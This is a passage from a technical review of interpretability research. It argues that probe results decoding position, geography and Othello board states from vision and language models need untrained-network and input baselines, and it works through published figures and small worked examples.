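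They also planned to vary the environment and to blur the pictures to match rodent eyesight. eLife lists the August 2024 version as not revised, so it contains neither test. If interpolation explains the decoding, moderate blur should do little harm and may even help. Changing the room seems the more informative experiment, especially if some rooms had bare walls or repeated the same furniture in several places.

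The same reviewer noted that rodents' spatial cells persist in the dark, whereas the cells in this model should disappear. In complete darkness every picture is identical, so no probe on these networks could recover the agent's position. Another reviewer observed that the units tuned to head direction also responded quite differently in different places, which suggests that they were responding to particular visual features. In the brain, most head-direction cells depend only weakly on the animal's location.

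The authors answered that they had offered the object-recognition network only as a null hypothesis, and that nobody should expect it to reproduce everything known about spatial cells. This is a fair defence of using the untrained network as a control, but it gives weaker support to the claim that spatial cell types are superfluous in the brain.

### The positions of people and animals in drawn scenes

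A reviewer also suggested repeating the experiment with some form of self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. DINOv3 is trained this way, and Kutluozen and colleagues compared it with its random initialisation, though they decoded the positions of objects instead of the viewer's. Their test set, SVG-World, contains program-generated drawings, each defined by 20 variables. These are the horizontal position, depth, facing direction and skin colour of each of four people, and the horizontal position and depth of each of two animals. The drawings use an oblique projection, so changing an object's depth also moves it across the picture.

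The program draws each layout in two visual styles, with 10,000 scenes per style. Kutluozen and colleagues used ridge regression with a fixed penalty to predict the 12 position variables, fitting on half the scenes and testing on the other half. The inputs were activations from DINOv3-B/16, a transformer with 16-pixel patches. They used either the network's summary vector, known as the CLS token, or the mean of all the patch vectors. Both have 768 dimensions. The held-out R², averaged over the two styles, was as follows:

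| Activations | People | Animals | All 12 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, summary vector | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Trained, mean of patches | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Untrained, summary vector | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

For the summary vector, the training gap is 0.48 for people and 0.70 for animals. Every animal position variable had an R² of at least 0.76 with trained weights and at most 0.31 with random ones. If the positions are spread evenly over their range, the trained score for animals, an R² of 0.88, corresponds to a typical error of about 10% of the range. The untrained score corresponds to about 26%, hardly better than the 29% from always guessing the mean.

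The fixed penalty exaggerates the overall gap between trained and untrained networks. With a cross-validated penalty, the untrained mean reached 0.66. Kutluozen and colleagues report that trained scores were then about 1.4 times the untrained ones, which implies a trained score of roughly 0.9. So about half of the original gap of 0.55 seems to have come from the fixed penalty. They report that the gap for animals remains.

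This is a much clearer advantage for training than Luo and colleagues found, but the experiments differ in several ways. In the laboratory, only the viewer moves, so the whole picture depends on the position and heading that the probe has to predict. In SVG-World, the probe has to predict each position variable from a picture in which 19 other numbers also vary. The SVG-World probe also receives only 768 activations, with no separate access to the individual patches.

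### Why small objects separate the two networks

The overlap between pictures explains part of the difference between people and animals. Suppose an object is a square of w by w pixels that can lie anywhere on a canvas. A ridge probe on pixels, or on random features that roughly preserve pixel similarities, predicts the object's position in a new scene mainly from the scenes it was fitted on in which the object overlaps its new position. Halving w leaves a quarter as many of these scenes and cuts the average overlap in them to a quarter, so the total overlap falls to a sixteenth.

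The rest of the scene varies as much as before. Two drawings with an animal in the same place can still differ in the positions, directions and colours of four people, and these differences affect many more pixels than the animal does. A probe can partly learn to ignore them if it has plenty of examples, but 5,000 fitted scenes may be too few when the signal is so small, and the ridge penalty makes the signal even harder to decode.

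An untrained transformer's summary vector probably adds to the difficulty, because with the usual small random weights every patch contributes about equally to it. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 196 patches, so an object that covers four of them affects about 2% of the average, compared with 8% for one that covers sixteen. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that training matters most for small foreground objects, where a rich set of features is not enough.

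Training can make the few patches that contain an animal stand out. The scores for the mean of the patches support this explanation, because the trained network reached 0.91 for animals even though the mean gives every patch the same weight. The patches with an animal must therefore differ from the others enough to affect the average, and in a way that depends on where they are. Averaging can then preserve position, just as global pooling preserves a dot's position when each pixel also includes its row and column numbers.

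People became harder to decode from the mean, with R² falling from 0.89 to 0.77. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute the pattern to spatial information that the patches preserve and the summary vector loses. This explanation fits the results for animals but not the drop for people. A large object may affect so many patches that averaging them blurs its exact location, but the experiment doesn't test this.

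Larger versions of DINOv3 also did better, with R² rising from 0.855 for the small model to 0.914 for the large one. The large model may do better because it produces more activations (1,024 against 384), not because it has learned more about position, since extra random features would improve decoding too. Separating learning from width would require the forward score of each model's own random initialisation under a well-chosen penalty. Kutluozen and colleagues propose measuring how quickly the gap closes as the number of features grows.

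### What the standard benchmarks can show about position

Kutluozen and colleagues repeated the comparison on three public datasets whose images vary in a few known properties. On dSprites, the R² was 0.42 with trained weights and 0.16 with random ones. On MPI3D, it was 0.85 with trained weights and 0.61 with random ones, and on 3D Shapes the two sets of weights tied. Each score summarises all of a dataset's properties, of which only some, or none, describe position.

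3D Shapes has no position variable. Its images show an object in a coloured room and vary in the colour of the floor, wall and object, the object's size and shape, and the viewing angle. A new wall colour changes a large share of the pixels, so an untrained network should represent it easily. The tie therefore fits the explanation based on object size, but it is not evidence that random weights can match trained ones at locating objects.

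MPI3D shows a robot arm holding an object. Two of the dataset's seven properties are the arm's settings along a horizontal and a vertical axis. The other five are the object's colour, shape and size, the background colour and the camera height. The summary score does not show whether the gap of 0.24 comes from the arm settings or from the other properties.

dSprites allows a more definite conclusion. Each picture shows one white shape on a black background, and the shape, its size, its orientation and its two coordinates vary. If the untrained score of 0.16 is the average over these five properties and none of them scores below zero, the R² for the two coordinates can be at most 0.40 on average. The limit applies when the other three properties score exactly zero, so the true value is probably lower.

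A linear readout of the pixels can do much better. If each pixel is weighted by its column number, as for the one-pixel dot, but with columns counted from the middle of the picture, the weighted sum is the shape's area times its horizontal offset. dSprites shapes come in six sizes, from half to full width, so the area varies fourfold and the sum is not exactly proportional to the offset. For a given kind of shape, this readout still predicts horizontal position with an R² of about 0.84, and the best linear readout must do at least as well.

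For position in dSprites, the raw pixels should therefore be a far stronger baseline than the untrained transformer. An untrained network preserves everything in its input only in principle. If its architecture averages the patches together or shrinks the differences between pictures, a linear probe may find less in the activations than in the pixels. A large gap between the trained and untrained networks can then mean that training made up for a disadvantage of the architecture, and the trained network may still be no better than the pixels for decoding position. Researchers need both baselines to tell whether training improved on the input or only offset that disadvantage.

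### Comparing trained networks with their raw input

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) include an input baseline in the main simulation of *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* LeJEPA is a self-supervised method that trains a network to give related views similar vectors, while a second term in the objective, SIGReg, keeps the distribution of the vectors close to Gaussian. The researchers draw N hidden variables, scramble them with an invertible nonlinear map and train an encoder on the result. They then measure how well a linear map recovers the hidden variables from the scrambled data, which is the baseline, and from the trained encoder's output. For comparison, they train encoders with InfoNCE, which pushes the vectors of unrelated views apart.

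| Hidden variables | R² from scrambled data | R² after SIGReg | R² after InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.781 | above 0.9999 | 0.951 |
| 16 | 0.734 | above 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| 128 | 0.739 | 0.9999 | 0.567 |
| 1,024 | 0.763 | 0.9996 | 0.720 |
| 4,096 | 0.768 | 0.663 | 0.727 |

The hidden variables are abstract numbers, but the case with two of them resembles a position on a plane. In that case, most of their variance was linearly decodable before any training, so training could raise R² by at most about 0.22. With 1,024 variables, InfoNCE training made the variables slightly harder to decode. R² fell from 0.763 for the scrambled data to 0.720, which might look like a partial success without the input baseline. SIGReg training also lowered R² with 4,096 variables, but when Klindt and colleagues increased the number of examples in each training step from 256 to 1,024, R² rose to 0.9994.

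They also trained LeJEPA encoders on pictures of a simulated robot arm with two joints, whose angles are spatial variables in the ordinary sense. When the pairs of related views came from a suitable random process, the R² for the joint angles was between 0.67 and 0.95 and increased with the correlation between the views. When the pairs were successive frames from a control program's attempts at a task, the R² was 0.71 for one joint and −0.03 for the other. These figures include no untrained encoder, but an untrained score could hardly be lower than −0.03, so the training gap for the second joint must be close to zero or negative.

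Klindt and colleagues used both kinds of control for photographs. They fitted linear probes to predict the annotations of ImageNet-X, which record how a photograph differs from typical pictures of the same kind of object, for example in pose, background or lighting. LeJEPA had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.677, ahead of several other trained networks, an encoder at initialisation and a pixel-based control, which scored 0.555. Guessing would score 0.5 if each annotation is a yes-or-no label, in which case training accounts for most of LeJEPA's improvement over guessing.

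This result provides little evidence about spatial decoding because the scores average over nine annotations, and annotations of this kind don't give coordinates. Some, such as pose, have a spatial aspect, but we can't tell from an average whether the advantage of training is large or small for those. The experiment is a good model for setting up controls, and someone could repeat it with object positions as the target.

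### A near-perfect score in a simple arena

Such controls matter most when the scene is simple. LeWorldModel applies the LeJEPA recipe to networks that predict the effects of actions, and Singh's reproduction in a two-room arena gave an R² of 0.9977 for the agent's position. If the positions are spread evenly, the typical error is about 1.4% of the arena's width. Without a baseline, this looks like strong evidence that the network has learned to encode the agent's position.

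Suppose, however, that the pictures show the arena from above and the agent is a dot of constant size on an unchanging background. The column-number readout then gives the agent's horizontal position exactly, apart from rounding to whole pixels. In a picture 64 pixels wide, that rounding would limit R² to about 0.9998. If the dot is several pixels across, a probe can learn suitable weights from a reasonable number of examples. A linear probe on the pixels could plausibly reach 0.9977 with no network at all.

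Singh found that the score was already similar after one pass through the training data. This suggests the same conclusion, but it can't replace an untrained baseline, because one pass includes many weight updates and networks often learn simple features early. The two missing numbers would be easy to obtain by running one probe on the pixels and another on the encoder before its first update. If the untrained encoder scored 0.99, for example, the training gap could not exceed 0.008, however much the network later learned about the arena.

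## Decoding latitude and longitude from untrained language models

Decoding geography from a language model with random weights should be much harder than decoding position from an untrained vision network, because a town's name usually contains little information about its location, while a photograph taken in a room contains plenty about where the camera stood. A high score from a trained language model should therefore be better evidence of learning than a high score from a trained vision network. Names do contain some geographic clues, however, and an untrained baseline would show how much of the score those clues explain.

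### The claim and its controls

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places around the world, each with at least 5,000 views of its Wikipedia page over three years. They passed each name through Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and saved the activations at the name's last token. (A token is the unit of text a language model processes, usually a short word or part of a longer one.) They then fitted ridge probes for latitude and longitude, choosing the penalty by cross-validation. At 60% of the model's depth, the held-out R² was 0.881 for the smallest model and 0.911 for the largest. For places within New York City, it was 0.219 to 0.359.

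Gurnee and Tegmark concluded from these results, and similar ones for dates, that language models learn linear representations of space and time and have the "basic ingredients of a world model". In their controls, probes with a hidden layer of 256 units did only slightly better than linear ones. Adding a prompt that asked for the latitude and longitude made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before each name lowered the scores. Probes fitted without one kind of place, such as natural landmarks, still located places of that kind fairly well.

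The main text includes no network with random weights, and most of these controls can't replace one. In the most demanding control, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes on all countries but one and tested them on the missing country. They worried that the model might encode only which country a place is in, in which case the probe could learn each country's coordinates from the labels and add them up. They measured the proximity error, which for a given place is the share of other places whose predictions land closer to its true location than its own prediction does. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when they left the country out, which is still far better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

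Countries share naming habits with their neighbours, though. If Peru is left out of the fitting set, the set still contains Spanish names from Ecuador, Bolivia and Chile. A probe that responds only to spelling could put Peruvian names somewhere in Latin America and do better than 0.5.

Two other results are better indirect evidence that training matters. Scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers, and there is no obvious reason to expect this in a random network. The Llama-2 models also scored much higher than the Pythia models. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per token, so random copies should get fairly similar scores, apart from the effects of their different tokenizers. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that Llama-2's advantage comes from the amount of training text, which was 2 trillion tokens for Llama-2 and 300 billion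 for Pythia.

A probe can also reach an R² near 0.9 without a very detailed map. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) compared the probes with a predictor that is given each place's true country and predicts that country's average position. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than that of any Llama-2 probe. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2-7B. It rose to 0.55 when Barenholtz removed the country information and fitted a new probe to what remained, so the activations contain more detail than the original probe recovered.

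### Clues in the names themselves

An untrained transformer maps each token to a random vector. Two such vectors with d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√d, which is ±0.036 for 768 dimensions and ±0.016 for 4,096. "Lima" is therefore no closer to "Cusco" than to "Oslo", so a probe can't interpolate between neighbouring towns.

The later layers do little to change this. In a transformer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the random weights are small, attention spreads almost evenly over all the tokens so far. The activation at the last token is then roughly that token's vector plus a random transformation of the average of the vectors for all the tokens in the name. A linear probe can give each token a contribution to the latitude and longitude and add these up. The nonlinear steps also produce features that respond to particular combinations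 of tokens, but these help mainly when a combination recurs.

A probe on an untrained network can locate a held-out name only through something the name shares with those used to fit the probe, often a piece such as "San", "-ville" or "-shire". Barenholtz found that Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of the names into more than one token, with a median of three, so there are many pieces to share. Spelling helps in the same way, because letter groups common in Polish or Welsh recur in names from Poland or Wales.

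Some names in the dataset include the region. About a quarter originally ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" to avoid probing at the token for the state. But attention carries information from "Iowa" to the last token even when the weights are random. They also noticed that the United Kingdom has many more railway stations in the data than any other country, so a name that ends in "station" is more likely to be British.

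The number of tokens in a place name may also be a clue to its location. Tokenizers built mainly from English text tend to split foreign names into more pieces. If every input begins with the same start marker, followed by a name of n tokens, uniform attention gives the marker a weight of 1/(n + 1) in the average. A linear probe can use this weight to distinguish short names from long ones.

Prompt wording helps only if it differs systematically from place to place. A fixed prompt adds nearly the same vector to every activation, and the probe's intercept absorbs it. Ten random tokens would lower an untrained network's score too, because they would make up most of the average, so the drop that Gurnee and Tegmark observed is not a sign of learning.

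A small example shows how much a probe can predict from tokens that place names share. Suppose a tokenizer splits four place names as in the table, all token vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and each name's activation is the sum of its two token vectors. A researcher fits a probe for longitude to San Diego and Nashville, with a negligible ridge penalty, and tests it on the other two.

| Name | Pieces | Use | True longitude | Prediction |
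|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | San + Diego | Fitting | 117° W | 117° W |
| Nashville | Nash + ville | Fitting | 87° W | 87° W |
| Knoxville | Knox + ville | Test | 84° W | 94.5° W |
| San Marino | San + Marino | Test | 12° E | 109.5° W |

The probe's intercept is the mean of the two fitted longitudes, 102° W. San Diego lies 15 degrees west of the mean, and the solution with the smallest weights splits that difference equally between the name's two pieces, so "San" and "Diego" each move the prediction 7.5 degrees west. "Nash" and "ville" each move it 7.5 degrees east. "Knox" and "Marino" have no effect because they don't occur in the fitting set. The probe's error for Knoxville is 10.5 degrees, compared with 18 degrees from always predicting 102° W. For San Marino, "San" moves the prediction in the wrong direction, increasing the error from 114 to 121.5 degrees. For a name with no familiar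 piece, such as Oslo, the probe predicts the mean.

With thousands of fitted names, the probe would learn that "San" is a weak clue and "Iowa" a strong one, but it would still have no information about a piece that was not in those names. With trained token vectors, a probe fitted on Italian towns can use "Marino" even if that piece is new, provided its vector is similar to those of other Italian words.

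When names contain no clues to location, the baseline R² drops to about zero. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, placed 1,024 points at random on a grid of 100 by 100 units and gave each an arbitrary identifier. They fitted a nonlinear probe to the last hidden states of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, for 90% of the points. On the remaining points, R² was −0.01 for one coordinate and −0.10 for the other. The average error was 39.2 units, about the same as the 38 units from always guessing the centre. After the researchers trained the model on sentences that gave distances and directions between pairs of points, both R² values were 1.00.

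The first model, which Xia and colleagues call untrained, is the ordinary pretrained model before any training on the map, not a network with random weights. But a random network couldn't do better, because the identifiers have no relation to the positions, so the final score clearly comes from training on the map. Researchers who use real place names have to measure the baseline.

### A random network that redraws the map

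Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tried to show that a probe can draw a world map from a network that has learned nothing. They took the file of places that Gurnee and Tegmark had released and kept those in countries that were then in the top ten of the FIFA football ranking. They gave the network a noisy version of each coordinate:

noisy coordinate = 0.5 × coordinate + 0.5 × ε

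Here ε is random noise from the normal distribution N(0, 5). Altmeyer and colleagues added many random features unrelated to geography, to imitate the irrelevant content in a language model's training text. They passed all the features through one untrained hidden layer with random weights and sigmoid units, which map any input to a value between 0 and 1. The layer had fewer units than there were input features. They then fitted a ridge probe to the layer's activations for some of the places and used it to predict the coordinates of the rest. They concede that the fit is "certainly not perfect", but conclude from the resulting map that the random layer had kept useful information about location.

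They argue that a probe's success alone can't show whether a network has a model of the world, because a probe can also succeed on a network without one. Llama-2's training text included Wikipedia, so it very probably contained coordinates or words closely correlated with them. A large enough set of activations is likely to retain such information, whether or not the network understands it. The random network retained it too, and nobody would say that this network understands geography.

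The argument is weakest in its analogy between the two inputs. The random network received the coordinates of every place, including the held-out ones, with only moderate noise. The noise has a standard deviation of at most 5 degrees, while Argentina and France are more than 60 degrees of longitude apart. If the longitudes in the sample had a standard deviation of 30 degrees, a probe on the noisy longitude, without any network, would reach an R² of about 0.97.

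Llama-2 receives only a name, such as "Lima", so coordinates in its training text can affect its activations only through weights learned from that text. Altmeyer and colleagues describe a language model as a large space onto which all features are first projected at random, before training gradually shapes the layers. This description doesn't clearly distinguish what was in the training text from what is in the input when the researcher fits the probe. An untrained language model has not been trained on any text, and its input is only a name, so the random projection has no coordinates to preserve.

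The demonstration shows that a map drawn by a probe is not proof of learning, and it confirms, in a geographic setting, that coordinates can still be decoded after a random nonlinear layer if they are in its input. It doesn't establish whether a random language model would yield a map from names, or how much of Llama-2's score would remain without training. To find out, the researchers would have had to give names to a random language model.

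Their doubts about understanding depend less on the analogy, because a trained network could encode the location of every town without using it. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves note that a good probe score doesn't imply the model uses the information.

### Randomized copies of Pythia-160m

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) comes closer to the missing experiment. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of statistical tests. The paper proposes running every analysis on randomized networks as well, to guard against similar errors in the study of neural networks.

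The geographic experiment used the same world places and Pythia-160m, the smallest of the Pythia models that Gurnee and Tegmark tested. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of each place name, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark used only the last token. They fitted ridge probes for latitude and longitude at each layer and computed R² with tenfold cross-validation. They then repeated the procedure on 100 randomized copies of the network.

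The test compares the trained network's score, T, with the scores of B randomized copies:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The trained network gets this value if it beats every copy, whether by 0.001 or by 0.5. The researchers therefore also report an effect size, Z, which measures how far the trained score is from the baseline.

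Each copy has randomly redrawn weights in its transformer blocks, the layers that contain attention and the other processing steps, but keeps the trained model's embeddings, the table that assigns a vector to each token. The copies are therefore not untrained networks in the sense used so far. They test whether training the blocks adds anything to what the trained embeddings already provide.

The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, with a Z-score of roughly 100 relative to random guessing. Passing them through random blocks lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks gave slightly better linear decoding than the random ones, and by the final layers the trained network was clearly ahead, with a Z-score of about 25. There is no gap at layer 0 because all the networks are identical before the first block.

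The researchers interpret the score at layer 0 as spatial structure in the raw embeddings. That probably explains some of it, but a probe on random token vectors would also score above zero, because tokens such as "Iowa" and "County" occur in both fitted and held-out names. With only 768 dimensions, the probe couldn't weight thousands of tokens independently, but it could still use the most frequent ones. The experiment doesn't include copies with random embeddings, so it can't separate what training put into the token vectors from what the probe learns about recurring tokens.

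A predictor could reach an R² of 0.45 on these data without anything like a map. Barenholtz assigns 32,603 places to a continent, 9,953 of them in the Americas. If the average longitude is 90° W for the Americas, 5° E for Europe, 20° E for Africa, 90° E for Asia and 145° E for Oceania, a predictor that uses only whether a place is in the Americas explains roughly 60% of the variance in longitude, even after allowing for the spread within continents. Latitude is harder to predict from such coarse information, but names that sound North American could account for a good part of the longitude score.

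### How a certain gap can be small

A Z of 25 sounds enormous, but it measures the gap against the variation between random copies. If Z is the difference between the trained score and the mean random score, divided by the standard deviation of the random scores, the size of the gap is

gap = Z × standard deviation of the random scores

If the random scores had a standard deviation of 0.004, a Z of 25 would correspond to a gap of 0.10 in R². With a standard deviation of 0.002, the gap would be only 0.05. Such small deviations are plausible because all the copies share the same embeddings and each score summarises predictions for tens of thousands of names, so redrawing the blocks should change it very little. A large Z means that the gap is very unlikely to come from a lucky draw of the random weights, but training may still have improved the decoding only slightly.

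The random blocks also make the comparison easier for the trained network, because they reduce R² by about 0.07. A trained network whose blocks left the embeddings unchanged would keep the R² of 0.45 from layer 0 and beat the randomized copies by about 0.07 at the last layer. With a standard deviation of 0.0028, it would also have a Z of 25, even though its blocks had added nothing. To find out whether the trained blocks improve the representation, we have to compare the last layer with layer 0 as well as with the random blocks.

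Barenholtz's results allow this comparison for two larger models. He averaged the trained input embeddings over each name's tokens and compared them with activations from a later layer, which he chose without using the test places. The R² values for latitude and longitude were as follows:

| Model | Averaged input embeddings | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.76 / 0.79 |
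| Llama-2-7B | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.88 / 0.88 |

The trained blocks add between 0.19 and 0.35, a substantial improvement. The embeddings of the two models are almost equally good, so Llama-2's advantage must come from its later processing. If random blocks lower the score in these models as they did in Pythia-160m, the gap between trained and random blocks would be even larger. The modest result for Pythia-160m is therefore weak evidence against Gurnee and Tegmark's claim about Llama-2, whose smallest version has more than 40 times as many parameters.

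In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) also found that probe scores rose consistently with model size. They fitted probes for the same places to many models and got a recognisable map even from tiny ones. As with the larger versions of DINOv3, the extra activations of a larger model could explain part of this trend. To test this, they concatenated each model's activations with a copy of themselves, which doubled the number of dimensions. The scores fell slightly, so they concluded that dimensionality alone did not cause the trend.

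This check is weaker than it looks, because a copied activation contains nothing new. With two identical copies, a ridge probe gives half of each weight to each copy, which halves the sum of the squared weights. Duplicating the activations is therefore equivalent to halving the ridge penalty. In a wider random network, by contrast, each extra unit responds to a new random combination of the tokens. An untrained version of each model would show how much the extra width contributes.

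Godey and colleagues also report that errors tend to be smaller in countries whose names occur more often in training text. This correlation may not reflect learning, even though word frequency in the training text can't affect random weights. The places come from English Wikipedia, so countries that English writers mention often may also supply more of the examples used to fit the probe, and a probe on an untrained network would then do better there too. The correlation was mild, and for the smallest model it was not statistically significant.

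### Static word embeddings as a second control

Comparing a trained model with an untrained one can show whether training matters, but not whether the trained model has learned more than which words tend to occur together, because an untrained network has learned nothing about text. Static word embeddings can test this, since they give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, and no network processes the name. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) found only limited geographic information in language models, and according to Barenholtz those models predicted city coordinates no better than static vectors did. On Gurnee and Tegmark's places, Barenholtz averaged the static vectors of the words in each name and got an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. The vectors of eastern places were closer to British spellings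 such as "learnt" and "centred", and those of western places to words such as "ucla" and "purdue". Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places with the same name, reached 0.79 for both coordinates. This matches Pythia-2.8B on the same places, but Llama-2-7B reached 0.89 and 0.90. Its median error was 758 km, against 2,448 km for the entry vectors. The comparison favours the entry vectors in one way, because Barenholtz matched each place to its Wikipedia entry in advance, while a language model has to work out from the name which place it refers to. When he left a whole continent out of the fitting set, every representation, including Llama-2-7B, predicted that continent's places less accurately than the mean of their coordinates would have.

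## Decoding boards, routes and movement from untrained sequence models

A list of moves, unlike a place name, can determine a position completely. Anyone who knows the rules of a board game can reconstruct the board by replaying the moves, and anyone with a street map can find the right corner by following a list of turns. The input therefore doesn't limit how well a probe can score. An untrained network hasn't learned to replay the moves, so its baseline score shows how much of the position a probe can recover without that computation.

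### Occupied squares and disc colours in Othello

Othello-GPT, the network in *Emergent World Representations*, is a transformer with eight layers and 512 activations per token. The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves, in which each token names the square where a player puts a disc. Probes then predicted whether each square was empty, black or white after the latest move. At the seventh layer, a probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares in the trained network and 26.2% in a randomly initialised one. The gap was much smaller for linear probes. At the third layer, where they were most accurate on the trained network, their error was 20.4%, compared with 27.6% for random weights.

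Random weights do this well because a square stays occupied once a player puts a disc on it, so occupancy depends only on which moves have been played, not on their order. As with the pieces of a place name, random attention at the latest token roughly averages the vectors of all n moves so far. The random vectors for the 60 possible moves are almost certainly linearly independent in 512 dimensions, so for each square a linear probe can use weights that give 1 for that square's token and 0 for the other 59. Applied to the average, these weights give 1/n if a player has used the square and 0 if not. Since n never exceeds 60, a threshold just below 1/60 separates the two cases.

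Disc colour is harder to decode. In Othello, a player who encloses a row of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the whole row, so a disc can change colour many times in a game. Its current colour depends on which player last placed or flipped it. An average of the moves loses their order, so it gives little information about colour. Later random layers mix each move with some information about when it occurred, but they don't compute flips.

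The error rates fit this explanation. About 47% of the squares are occupied, which is the error rate of always guessing "empty". A predictor that knew exactly which squares were occupied and tossed a coin for the colours would be wrong on half of those, or 23.5%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, also measured a guess based on move number alone. For each square and each point in the game, they chose the most common state in 60,000 games, which was right 61.8% of the time. The figures come from somewhat different sets of games, but they form a clear sequence:

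| Basis of the prediction | Squares misread |
|---|---|
| None (always "empty") | 47% |
| Square and move number | 38.2% |
| Untrained network, layer 7, nonlinear probe | 26.2% |
| Exact occupancy, coin toss for colour | 23.5% |
| Trained network, layer 7, nonlinear probe | 1.7% |

The untrained network does 12 points better than the guess from move number, so its activations carry information about the particular game. Nearly all of that information could be about occupancy.

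The trained network's linear error of 20.4% is also only slightly below the coin-toss figure, so *Emergent World Representations* concluded that any internal board did not have a simple linear form. Nanda and colleagues found that the difficulty lay in the labels. Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe for black and white can't account for that change. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, linear probes on the same trained network reached 99.6% accuracy. The training gap can therefore depend heavily on how researchers code the target.

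Nanda and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to a randomly initialised network, but its reported accuracy of 34% to 37% is hard to believe. Always guessing "empty" would be right about half the time, and *Emergent World Representations* reports 71% to 73% for a similar probe. Random guessing among three labels would be right about a third of the time, so the probe may not have fitted properly, possibly because the activations were very small or the learning rate was unsuitable. The 37% should therefore not serve as the baseline for the 99.6%.

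*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) provides a better comparison by measuring how far a probe's score exceeds a floor, which is the score that a simple part of the input already allows. One floor for Othello uses where each player placed discs but ignores the flips. When discs are labelled black or white, this floor is 0.768, slightly above the 0.745 from the trained network's activations. When they are labelled mine or theirs, the floor is 0.808 and the activations reach 0.986. The full list of moves determines the board, so the highest possible score is 1, and the activations cover about 93% of the distance from the floor to that maximum. This is strong evidence that training taught the network to compute flips.

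A floor of this kind also helps in judging very small networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a trained Othello-GPT with a single layer. Such a probe might score well even if the layer computes no flips. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. Averaging each player's moves separately shows who placed each disc, which is the information in Garg's floor. A probe on a single-layer network would have to score clearly above 0.81 to show that the network computes more than this.

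### How random attention reveals a token's place

The guess from move number is an important control because a probe can decode the move number from an untrained transformer even when it isn't in the input. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) left out a transformer's position embeddings and froze the network at its random initial weights. They fed it sequences of 512 random vectors, so the content carried no information about order, and trained a small nonlinear probe to predict each token's position. Always guessing the middle would be wrong by 128 positions on average. The probe's error was lower, and it fell as they added layers.

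The information comes from causal attention, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Chi and colleagues used vectors of d = 768 numbers, H = 12 attention heads and random weights with a standard deviation σ of 0.02. The scores that determine attention then have a variance of d²σ⁴/H, or about 0.008, so every token spreads its attention almost evenly. The token at place m receives an average of m independent vectors, and averaging more vectors gives a smaller result. The variance of the attention output at place m is

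d²σ⁴ / m ≈ 0.094 / m

This is 0.094 for the first token, 0.0094 for the tenth and 0.00018 for the last. Normalisation in the next layer removes the overall size of the vector, but the proportion of the vector that comes from the token's own input still varies with m.

Early positions are much easier to decode than late ones. The length of a single random vector with 768 entries gives the variance of its entries only to within about 5% to 10%. A probe that sees only the first attention output could therefore locate the 20th token to within one or two positions, but the 400th only to within 20 to 40. Chi and colleagues likewise note that the variance levels off for late tokens. The effect disappears in networks such as BERT, where every token attends to the whole sequence, because all the averages contain the same number of vectors.

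In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) describe a second trace of order. Two neighbouring tokens average nearly the same set of earlier vectors, so their outputs are similar. If attention is exactly even and the input vectors are orthogonal, the cosine similarity of the outputs at places m and n, with m the smaller, is

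√(m/n)

For place 10, this gives 0.95 with place 11, 0.71 with place 20 and 0.32 with place 100.

Zuo and colleagues measured how often a token's vector is more similar to that of the nearer of two earlier tokens. Before the first attention layer, the proportion was close to the 0.5 expected by chance. After one random layer it was 0.97 to 0.99, and it stayed at 0.99 or above through the sixth. Training on short tasks, such as reversing a string of digits, lowered the proportion at the sixth layer to between 0.76 and 0.85. Similarity within one sequence doesn't give a probe a token's absolute position, however, because the vectors differ between sequences. The probe also needs something like the vector's length, or a comparison with other tokens in the same sequence.

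The calculation assumes that all the tokens are different. This is true in Othello, because each square can be played only once, but not in ordinary text, where repeated words make the averages shrink more slowly.

Many spatial variables change with the time since the start of a route. An explorer who always sets out from the same door will usually be farther from it after 100 steps than after five, so a probe could predict the distance partly from the step count. A probe on an untrained transformer would therefore beat a constant guess even if the transformer kept no information about the route. Comparing the probe with a guess based only on the step count would reveal this.

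### Chess games as strings of characters

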